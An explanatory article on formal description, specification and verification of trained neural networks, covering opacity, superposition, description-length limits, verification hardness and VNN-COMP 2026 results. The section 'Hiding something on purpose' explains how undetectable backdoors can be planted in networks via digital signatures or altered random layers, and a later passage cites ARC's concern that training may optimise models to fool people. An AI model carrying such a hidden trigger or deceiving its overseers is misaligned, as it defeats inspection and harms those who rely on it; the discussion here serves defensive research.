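# Describing trained neural networks formally, and stating goals for models that cannot be read

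## Formal descriptions, formal goals and what makes a trained model opaque

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Image classifiers, chatbots and the pedestrian detectors in cars are all neural networks. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, normally sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the function fits a collection of examples. Anyone who has the trained network's file can list every weight and repeat every calculation, but people mostly cannot work out from the weights what the network computes, as a programmer can by reading a program. This makes it hard to prove things about a trained network, or to write down a goal for one if the goal mentions anything beyond raw inputs and outputs.

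### How a network works and what training leaves in it

A network calculates in layers. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that break safety requirements, uses the standard definition, in which the network is a chain of functions $N = f_k \circ \cdots \circ f_1$ and each layer computes

$$f_i(z) = \sigma_i(W_i z + b_i).$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer. The matrix $W_i$ forms weighted sums of them, $b_i$ adds a constant to each sum, and $\sigma_i$ is a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The term "weights" usually covers both $W_i$ and $b_i$. The numbers that an internal layer produces for a given input are its *activations*, which change with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

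A network can be small enough to read. Suppose one controls a car's brakes and takes two inputs, the distance $d$ to an obstacle in metres and the speed $v$ at which the car is approaching it in metres per second. One internal unit computes $h = \max(0,\ 4v - d)$, and the car brakes if $h$ is above zero. At 10 metres per second, $h$ is 10 when the obstacle is 30 metres away, so the car brakes. When the obstacle is 50 metres away, $h$ is zero and the car does not brake. The weights 4 and −1 make the car brake when the collision is less than four seconds away.

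Real weights do not come about like that. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of training: a network $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together; a set of examples; a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which measures how badly the network does on the examples; and an update rule such as

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

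The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The rule moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with $\eta$ setting the step size, and repeats this many times. People write every part of this procedure, but not the network it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

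Trained networks do contain some orderly structure. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. This means that a particular weighted sum of the activations rises when the property is present. Barez and colleagues describe early visualisation work that found edge detectors in the first layers of an image network and more complicated patterns in deeper layers. They also describe how researchers who inspected individual neurons in text networks found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour.

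Researchers also look for features with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information but not that the network uses it, which is much of why probes are difficult to interpret.

A *world model* is a representation of how the world works, used to predict the results of actions. A network may learn one during training, or engineers may write one by hand, for instance as equations for how cars and people move.

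### Description, specification and proof

People use "formalising a network" to mean three different things. A *formal description* is a mathematical statement of what a network computes, precise enough for a machine to check. A *specification* is a mathematical statement of what a network or system must do. A *proof* establishes that the network meets the specification on every input the specification covers, including untested ones.

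In the two-input network, each job takes one line. The description is the formula for $h$ together with the rule that the car brakes when $h$ is positive. A specification might require the car to brake whenever $d < 4v$. The proof is that if $d < 4v$, then $4v - d$ is positive, so $h$ is positive and the car brakes. The description and specification are easy to confuse here because they look so alike, but the specification can change while the description stays correct. If the manufacturer decides it wants five seconds of warning instead of four, the specification becomes $d < 5v$. The network then fails the specification, because at 10 metres per second and a distance of 45 metres it does not brake.

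Researchers use two approaches to describe networks that are too big to read, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Some first split the network into components and then try to work out what each one does, while others start with a list of concepts the network might use and look for components that match.

Proof has its own requirements. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set out the three things a verifier, the program that searches for the proof, takes as input: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and the property $\Phi$ that the system must have. The verifier answers yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample. $E$ is a world model in the hand-written sense. When the system is a network on its own, the question usually takes the form that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025),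 in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give:

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

or, for every input that meets condition $P$, the output meets condition $Q$. A verifier works directly from the weights, so a proof of this kind needs no readable description of the network. It does need $P$ and $Q$, and somebody has to write those.

### Why weights are harder to read than source code

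In ordinary code such as `if pedestrian_ahead: apply_brakes()`, the names record what the author meant. Modules show which parts the author thought of as separate, and types show what kind of thing each value should be. A trained network has none of these. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a program learned from data rather than specified analytically, and lists strong coupling between its components as one difference from ordinary software. The usual loss measures only fit to the examples, so nothing in training favours a layout that people can follow. Networks also seem to store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement known as superposition, which makes them harder to read. *Opacity* is the resulting condition, in which all of a model's numbers are available but their meaning and organisation are not.

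An experiment in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) illustrates that a network's weights don't include the names of its classes. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model, every weight of some small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, with no tools and no way of running them. One classifier sorted the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Claude named the collection and correctly picked out a pattern in the last layer that separates the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions, which did not reduce accuracy. Claude again grouped the right four outputs together, but it named them in the collection's usual order, so the names were wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so thoroughly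 that the classifier was useless, Claude still offered CIFAR-10 as its best guess, at 45% confidence. These are single runs with one model, and a reader with tools might do better by tracing which image patterns drive which output. Still, the list that assigns "aeroplane" to output 2 is stored outside the network, so a reader cannot find it in the weights.

A neural network is not necessarily opaque. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) examines a network for the arcade game Breakout that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote directly as weights, without training. Two AI agents translated the network back into Python. They had the game's rules and a key to the inputs and outputs, and could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both found that the network ignores the bricks. Many of its units switch fully on or fully off, much like an `if` statement, because the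 weights implemented a program from the start.

Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. They are right about access, and few sciences can measure what they study so well. But someone trying to understand a particular trained network still has no way to interpret those numbers.

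### Three vocabularies for a statement

Anyone who writes a statement about a model has to pick the variables to write it in. They can use the network's inputs and outputs, such as pixel values and a brake signal. They can use its internal variables, meaning activations and whatever features people have found in them. Or they can use states of the world: cars, people, distances. (The set of variables in which a model or a person describes the world is its *ontology*, and a model's need not match a person's.)

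Sometimes a network's inputs are almost exactly the real-world quantities that a goal concerns. The oldest benchmark in network verification, ACAS Xu, concerns an aircraft controller with five inputs, which measure the distance, angles and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder. Cordeiro and colleagues recount that its engineers required the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Because each input is a named quantity, this requirement translates into a range for each of the five numbers and one condition on the output.

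Usually there is more of a gap. Software turns something in the world into numbers by an embedding function $e$, the network $f$ processes them, a function $u$ turns the result back into something meaningful, and the surrounding program $s$ acts on it. Cordeiro and colleagues split a proof about the whole program into three lemmas:

$$\Xi(f), \qquad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)).$$

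The network has a property $\Xi$, stated in terms of numbers. Any network with $\Xi$, once wrapped in $e$ and $u$, has a property $\Phi$, stated in terms of the problem. Any component with $\Phi$ gives the whole program the property $\Psi$ that people wanted. Verifiers mostly check $\Xi$.

The two-input network shows how the middle step can go wrong. If a supplier swaps in a sensor that gives speed in kilometres per hour, a speed of 10 metres per second reaches the network as 36, and the car brakes for an obstacle within 144 metres instead of 40. The proof about the network is still valid, but it now has little bearing on how the car behaves on the road.

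### The braking rule, three times over

People naturally state the rule that a car must brake when a pedestrian is ahead as a rule about the world. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency braking system called SMIRK that runs in a driving simulator. Its top requirement is to brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". *Vehicle* (2024), which presents a specification language of the same name, stresses an advantage of this vocabulary, which is that experts on the problem can check the rule without knowing any machine learning. But somebody has to define "pedestrian", "collision course" and "imminent".

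US law shows what such definitions look like in practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires braking "when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent", and its performance test replaces the pedestrian with a mannequin. In one version, an adult mannequin crosses from the right at 5 km/h, and the car, approaching at anything from 10 to 60 km/h, must not touch it. Two other tests check for braking without cause, one with a steel plate lying on the road and one with a gap between two stationary vehicles. Whether a car meets these requirements can be checked, and cars do fail. The regulator's announcement of November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, proposes moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to 2031 and reports that 2025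 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. But a car could pass every run and still fail to brake for a person who does not look much like the mannequin.

Written in terms of inputs and outputs, the rule is that $f(x)$ is "brake" for every camera image $x$ that shows a pedestrian ahead. This requires a definition of the set of such images, but SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels (360,960 in total), and no known formula over pixel values picks out people. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from Georgetown University's CSET, gives finding the traffic light in a grid of pictures as a task whose designer can fairly easily write a precise description of the target. That is true of a description in English, but if anyone could write one in terms of pixels, there would be little reason to train a network for the task.

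Borg and colleagues instead translate their top requirement into targets for the detector, which must achieve 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. The targets apply once the radar estimate is that a collision is less than four seconds away, and only in clear daylight on a rural road with at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. They replace "if and only if" with percentages of labelled images, and the labels define what counts as a pedestrian. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network $g$ to recognise stop signs and uses $g$ as the definition. Under this approach, the braking rule would be that $f$ must brake whenever $g$ reports a pedestrian. A verifier can check $f$ against that rule, but any mistake in $g$ becomes part of the rule.

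Seshia and colleagues prefer to specify the behavior of the whole car rather than the detector, for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This avoids having to define a pedestrian. The environment model $E$ then becomes the difficult part, and they concede that it may be impossible even to list the variables for rush-hour traffic.

The rule about internal variables might run: whenever the network represents a pedestrian ahead, it brakes. If $a(x)$ stands for the activations of some layer on input $x$, and $w$ for the direction that carries the feature, this becomes

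$$\forall x:\ w \cdot a(x) > c \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = \text{brake}.$$

With this rule, nobody needs to define a pedestrian in pixels, but somebody has to find $w$ and the threshold $c$, show that they really stand for "pedestrian ahead", and do it again after retraining, which changes the weights. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifying verification problems, cannot express properties of hidden neurons. The rule is broken only when the network detects a pedestrian and the car drives on. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog therefore satisfies it, since the feature never goes above $c$.

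### The order of work

Someone who needs a checkable statement about a real model must first choose what to state and in which vocabulary. If the statement mentions internal variables, they must then find a description of those variables, often using a *replacement network*, a more readable network trained to stand in for part of the original (sparse autoencoders are the best-known kind). Next, they test the description for *faithfulness*, or how closely it matches what the original computes. A faithful description can support a proof or, where a proof is infeasible, a *mechanistic estimate*, which derives the network's likely behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. They state the goal last, because a goal that expresses "pedestrian" in the model's own variables depends on the earlier steps having identified the right variables. A goal about inputs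 and outputs alone does not require most of these steps, provided somebody can write down $P$.

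## Why trained networks lack a short formal description

A trained network's weights and layer formula together give an exact formal description of it. But people lack a description that is short enough to work with and uses terms they understand.

Making a description shorter does not by itself make it much easier to understand. The ACAS Xu aircraft controllers originally took their advice from a lookup table of about two gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks, totaling less than three megabytes, can replace it. The networks are effectively a summary of the table, several hundred times shorter, but they are harder to read, since anyone can look up a row in the table and see what the aircraft will do. Discussing compression in general, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) remark in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*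 that it isn't obvious that a zip file gives anyone a better understanding than the original file.

Researchers give several reasons why better descriptions are hard to get. Some concern whether a short description exists at all, while others imply that finding one could take impractically long even if it exists.

### Counting cases

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, z)$, like the unit $h$ in the braking example. For a given input, each ReLU is either on and outputs $z$, or off and outputs 0. Once you know which ones are on, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In principle, a list of cases can therefore describe the network exactly, with one formula for each pattern of on and off units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$.

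That number rules out writing the list, but it does not rule out a short description of some other kind. The function

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) + \cdots + \max(0, x_{300})$$

also uses 300 ReLUs, and all $2^{300}$ patterns really occur, yet the formula fits on one line.

Trained networks also seem to use far fewer patterns than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with $N$ units and $d$ inputs, and found that with random weights the average number of patterns is at most about

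$$\frac{N^d}{d!}.$$

Each unit in the first layer cuts the space of inputs in two, so the number of units and the number of inputs limit how many pieces the cuts can make. With one input, 300 cuts divide a line into 301 pieces. Counting the same way for 300 units and five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, gives about $2 \times 10^{10}$ pieces.

The proof covers random weights, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that its assumptions could fail during training. So they also counted patterns on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space while networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. The count started near $N^2/2$ and changed little over 20 passes through the data. It stayed similarly low when they trained networks to memorise random labels, even though more patterns would have helped with that task. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports a related result for the simpler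 case of a line or curve through the input space. The number of pieces along it grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, rather than exponentially, which would require very special weights.

Twenty billion cases are still far too many to read, and Hanin and Rolnick's bound gets weaker as the number of inputs rises. Once a network has at least as many inputs as units, the bound goes back to $2^N$. Images from the SMIRK camera have far more than 300 pixels, so for a 300-unit network that takes them as input, the bound is no lower than the original count.

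### More features than neurons

A list of features might describe a trained network better than a list of cases. Superposition makes the features harder to list, because they correspond to overlapping directions in activation space instead of individual neurons, so labeling each neuron would not produce the list.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values may be negative, and has to represent three features. It could use the direction $(1, 0)$ for a pedestrian, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for a cyclist and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for a traffic cone. When several are present, the layer adds their directions together. A later layer reads each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and summing:

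| Present in the image | Activations | Pedestrian reading | Cyclist reading | Cone reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so the scheme works perfectly when one feature is present and tolerably when two are. When all three are present, the activations are the same as for an empty road. The first neuron also has no single meaning, since a value of −0.5 could come from a cyclist or a cone.

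Larger layers can store many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other. Computing with the features takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. They also construct networks that come close to this limit when each feature is a logical AND of two others. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 features.

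Superposition rules out describing a network by listing what each neuron means, but a short description in terms of directions might still exist. Because the directions overlap, an exact description is longer. "This layer detects pedestrians, cyclists and cones" is a good summary of the example, but it is wrong when all three appear together. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has an agreed formal definition of a feature. Simon and colleagues list this among their ten open problems, and until someone solves it, the number of features in a real network will depend partly on how researchers look for them.

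### How short a description can be

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "01" repeated a million times, which a one-line program can print. A random string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

Most functions, like the random string, have no short description. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits, but $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways of assigning yes or no to every 20-bit input, so almost none of those functions has a program that short. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this kind of counting to argue that random functions are inherently unexplainable. A trained network, however, is not a random function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that does well on unseen examples must have picked up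 regularities in the data, which make a shorter description possible.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how much there is to understand. A random string has very high complexity, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it. *Sophistication* is meant to measure only the structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains it by splitting an object's description into a program that specifies a set of similar objects and some random-looking bits that pick out one member of the set. Sophistication is the length of the program alone. For a network, the hope is that the program captures the algorithm it learned and the remaining bits record accidents such as its random starting weights. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity or sophistication, though versions that limit the program's running time are computable.

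Some networks do have a short description, but it isn't helpful. ARC's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without a set of training examples. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce every weight. But you would have to run the training again to learn anything about the network from this description. ARC suggests that a useful description might be a series of programs, each longer than the last and quicker to run.

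Rao proves that any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the network must be wrong on at least one input. If the explanation matched the network everywhere, a program for the explanation would also be a program for the network, so the network could not be more complex than the explanation. The proof doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, which could be for one image in a trillion or for half of them. If the measure is average error, the result also requires every input to have some chance of occurring, because otherwise all the mistakes could fall on inputs that never occur. Rao also finds that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler. In a ReLU network, for example, a single weighted sum is exact across any region where the same units stay on.

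Suzuki and Wang connect the length of an explanation to how well the network performs. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(e_X)] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)].$$

Here $Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right output $Y$ for input $X$, so the first term is small for a good model. The explanation $e_X$ has length $\ell(e_X)$ in bits, and it must be complete enough for a fixed program to recover the model's probabilities from it. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $Y$ from $X$. The inequality holds because the recovered probabilities let you encode $Y$ in about $-\log Q(Y \mid X)$ bits. The explanation and this code together form a program that produces $Y$ from $X$, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program.

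Suzuki and Wang conclude that a good model in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a program can always just print the answer, so $C(Y \mid X)$ is never much more than the length of the answer. If a network outputs only "brake" or "don't brake", the answer is a single bit, and the inequality barely limits how short the explanation can be. For a chatbot's 500-word reply, it might require an explanation about as long as the reply, which is tiny compared with a file of billions of weights. Suzuki and Wang note that they consider only complete faithfulness and ignore running time. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, which seems sensible even without the theorem.

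### How hard a description is to find

Even when a good description exists, finding it may be impractical. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long on the hardest cases. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would solve them all quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

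Networks can be this hard to analyze because they can encode logic puzzles. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ is 1 only when both are 1, so a single ReLU can act as an AND gate. NOT is $1 - a$. Someone can combine these gates into a network whose output is positive exactly when the input solves a given puzzle. Proving that the output is never positive then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

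Finding small circuits is also hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the problem of finding a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input. This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. It remains hard for shallow networks, and many of the problems they study remain hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable. For some harder variants, even checking a proposed circuit can be hard.

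Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier goal, a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which matches the network and contains at least one component that it cannot do without. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much is lost by settling for this or similar goals. One of their examples is a circuit that computes $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Removing any one of the three parts makes the output wrong, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three, although $x_2$ alone would be enough. However, the weaker goals take much less computation. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of ten tests, while finding a circuit from which no one part can be removed can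 take on the order of a million.

### Hiding something on purpose

The most extreme examples come from cryptography. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network and can trigger with a secret change to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to plant one. In the first, the altered network checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. People who can run the network but not inspect it have no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the original.

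The other construction applies to certain simple networks whose hidden layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker draws that layer from a subtly altered distribution and then trains the network normally. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an unaltered network, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The network's behaviour still has a short description, which is that it classifies inputs normally unless the secret pattern is present. The attacker knows this description, but nobody else can feasibly find it.

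*Indistinguishability obfuscation* extends the worry to programs in general. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from, even if one was neatly organised and the other a tangle. ARC reports that most cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible. ARC argues that if someone scrambled a model's weights like this, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, so it plans to watch training as well.

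Both arguments assume that somebody wants to hide something. They matter a great deal to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, but they do not show that ordinarily trained models contain anything hidden. An obfuscated program is a very particular kind of program, and nobody has shown that training produces one by accident.

### Do the worst cases apply to ordinary networks?

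The small networks that researchers have tested are much easier to analyze than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks obey the "clear of conflict" rule in certain encounters. For one type of encounter, their program had to consider a unit's on and off states separately about 52,000 times in total. That is roughly 1,200 times per network, compared with a theoretical maximum of around $10^{90}$ cases. The program ran out of time on another property, so trained networks are not always easy to analyze. Despite the hardness results, Hadad and colleagues have since found circuits that provably match image classifiers across continuous ranges of inputs, but they used standard test models rather than anything close to a modern chatbot.

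Adolfi and colleagues study the worst case because, they argue, researchers don't yet know which assumptions about real networks are safe. They add that experiments suggest the worst case reflects real difficulty, since existing search methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't match the network. Those failures could equally come from poor search methods. ARC gives a stronger reason for caution. It points out that training heavily optimises a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. If so, a model's behaviour on typical inputs would be a bad guide to the rare cases that matter most.

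Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging. They point to simplified networks for which mathematicians can solve the training process exactly, and to regularities that hold across very different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. If networks share mechanisms, a description of what they have in common could be simpler than a description of any one network. Critics say that decades of work have produced no such theory. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually took decades to develop too, and that researchers now have far more to measure.

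The theory they have in mind would mostly predict averages and other broad statistics, and they say it should not try to describe everything. It might predict how a network's error falls as the network grows without providing a formula for "pedestrian". So their prediction could come true and an engineer could still lack a short description of a particular model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the hope that such descriptions exist into a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good explanations. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. They offer no argument that the conjecture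 is true and do not define the class of systems, so for now it is closer to a working assumption than to a testable claim.

The theorems about description length don't refute either form, because an explanation can cover everything important and still be wrong about some detail. But the weak form would not be enough to prove the braking rule, because one would still need to know that the unexplained part of the network's behaviour never includes failing to brake for a pedestrian.

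## Writing and proving statements about inputs and outputs

A verifier needs only a network's weights, not a readable description of them, to prove that every input meeting condition $P$ gives an output meeting condition $Q$. People usually write $P$ and $Q$ as ranges or linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets $P$ but whose output breaks $Q$. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, and showing that none exists proves the statement. The verifier can also run out of time before it finds a counterexample or proves that there is none.

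Running the network on sample inputs can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, so verifiers calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Bounding a two-unit network

Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

$$f(x) = h_1 - h_2, \qquad h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 1).$$

Suppose someone wants to prove that $f(x) \leq 1.5$ whenever $x$ is between 0 and 2. The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity could take. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2. Since $x - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. Since $f = h_1 - h_2$, $f$ is at least $0 - 1 = -1$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$. These bounds are correct, but the range $[-1, 2]$ is too wide to prove or disprove that $f$ stays at or below 1.5.

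The true range is $[0, 1]$. The intervals are too wide because they treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. $f$ could equal 2 only if $x$ were 2 in one unit and at most 1 in the other.

A verifier can split the range at $x = 1$, where $h_2$ switches on. To the left of the split, $h_2$ is 0 and $f(x) = x$, which runs from 0 to 1. To the right, plain intervals still give $[0, 2]$, but both units are on, so a verifier that keeps their formulas gets $f(x) = x - (x - 1) = 1$. Together the two halves give $[0, 1]$, which proves the statement.

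### Bound propagation and branch and bound

α,β-CROWN, a verifier led from the University of Illinois, combines the same two ideas on a much larger scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its core method as *linear bound propagation*. Instead of a smallest and largest number, it carries a linear formula above and below each quantity. A ReLU that stays on or off across the whole range is already linear. One that might switch, such as $h_2$, goes between two straight lines:

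$$\alpha(x - 1) \ \leq\ h_2 \ \leq\ \frac{x}{2} \qquad \text{for } 0 \leq x \leq 2 \text{ and any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

Substituting these into $f$ gives

$$\frac{x}{2} \ \leq\ f(x) \ \leq\ x - \alpha(x - 1).$$

The lower bound is never below 0. The upper bound depends on the slope $\alpha$. It reaches 2 when $\alpha = 0$ and is 1 everywhere when $\alpha = 1$. The program tunes slopes like this one by gradient steps, much as training tunes weights. In this example, a good slope recovers the true range without splitting.

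In deeper networks the gaps between the lines add up, and even the best slopes can leave the bounds too loose. The verifier then uses *branch and bound*. It picks a unit that could be on or off, bounds each case separately, and splits again only where the answer is still unclear, so it avoids checking most of the possible on–off patterns.

The β part makes use of the assumption behind each case. When $h_2$ is off, $f(x) = x$, but if the verifier still considers every $x$ up to 2, its upper bound is 2. It has assumed that $1 - x \geq 0$, so adding a positive multiple of $1 - x$ cannot make the bound wrong:

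$$f(x) \ \leq\ x + \beta(1 - x).$$

With $\beta = 1$ the bound drops to 1. This way the verifier never has to compute the exact set of inputs that switch the unit off, which can be very complicated in a deep network.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a statement and a time limit. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks. In 2026 the main track grew to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks include image classifiers, controllers, power grids, malware detection and database systems.

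α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems came from safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the figure is 91%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that does no splitting, still settled 1,551, so a good share of the problems are fairly easy.

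The results for α,β-CROWN vary a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
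| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard a statement about it is to prove. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of the statements about it let only a single pixel change, and fewer units are likely to switch when fewer inputs can vary. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, uses software that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more units that might switch, which makes the same statement harder to prove.

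Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The ones in the competition have two or three layers. Their solve rate was 61.5%, partly because the proposers removed problems that a basic method could already prove. Even so, small transformers are hard to verify, and no network in the competition is close to the size of a modern chatbot.

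A verifier is itself a complicated program and can have bugs. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. However, ACT incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the proposers had removed most of the transformer problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch. The α,β-CROWN figure is probably safer, though that tool also incurred a penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Some verifiers can write out a proof for a simpler program to check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

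### A new language, and the trouble with rounding

Verifiers read their statements in a language called VNN-LIB. The original version had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants of it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give its successor a precise grammar, a system of number types and a mathematical meaning for every query, and they formalised the whole standard in Agda, a program for checking proofs. Apart from a line giving the version, the query for the two-unit network would look like this:

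```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 2.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 1.5))
```

The assertions describe a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. If the verifier answers "unsatisfiable", $f$ never exceeds 1.5 on this range.

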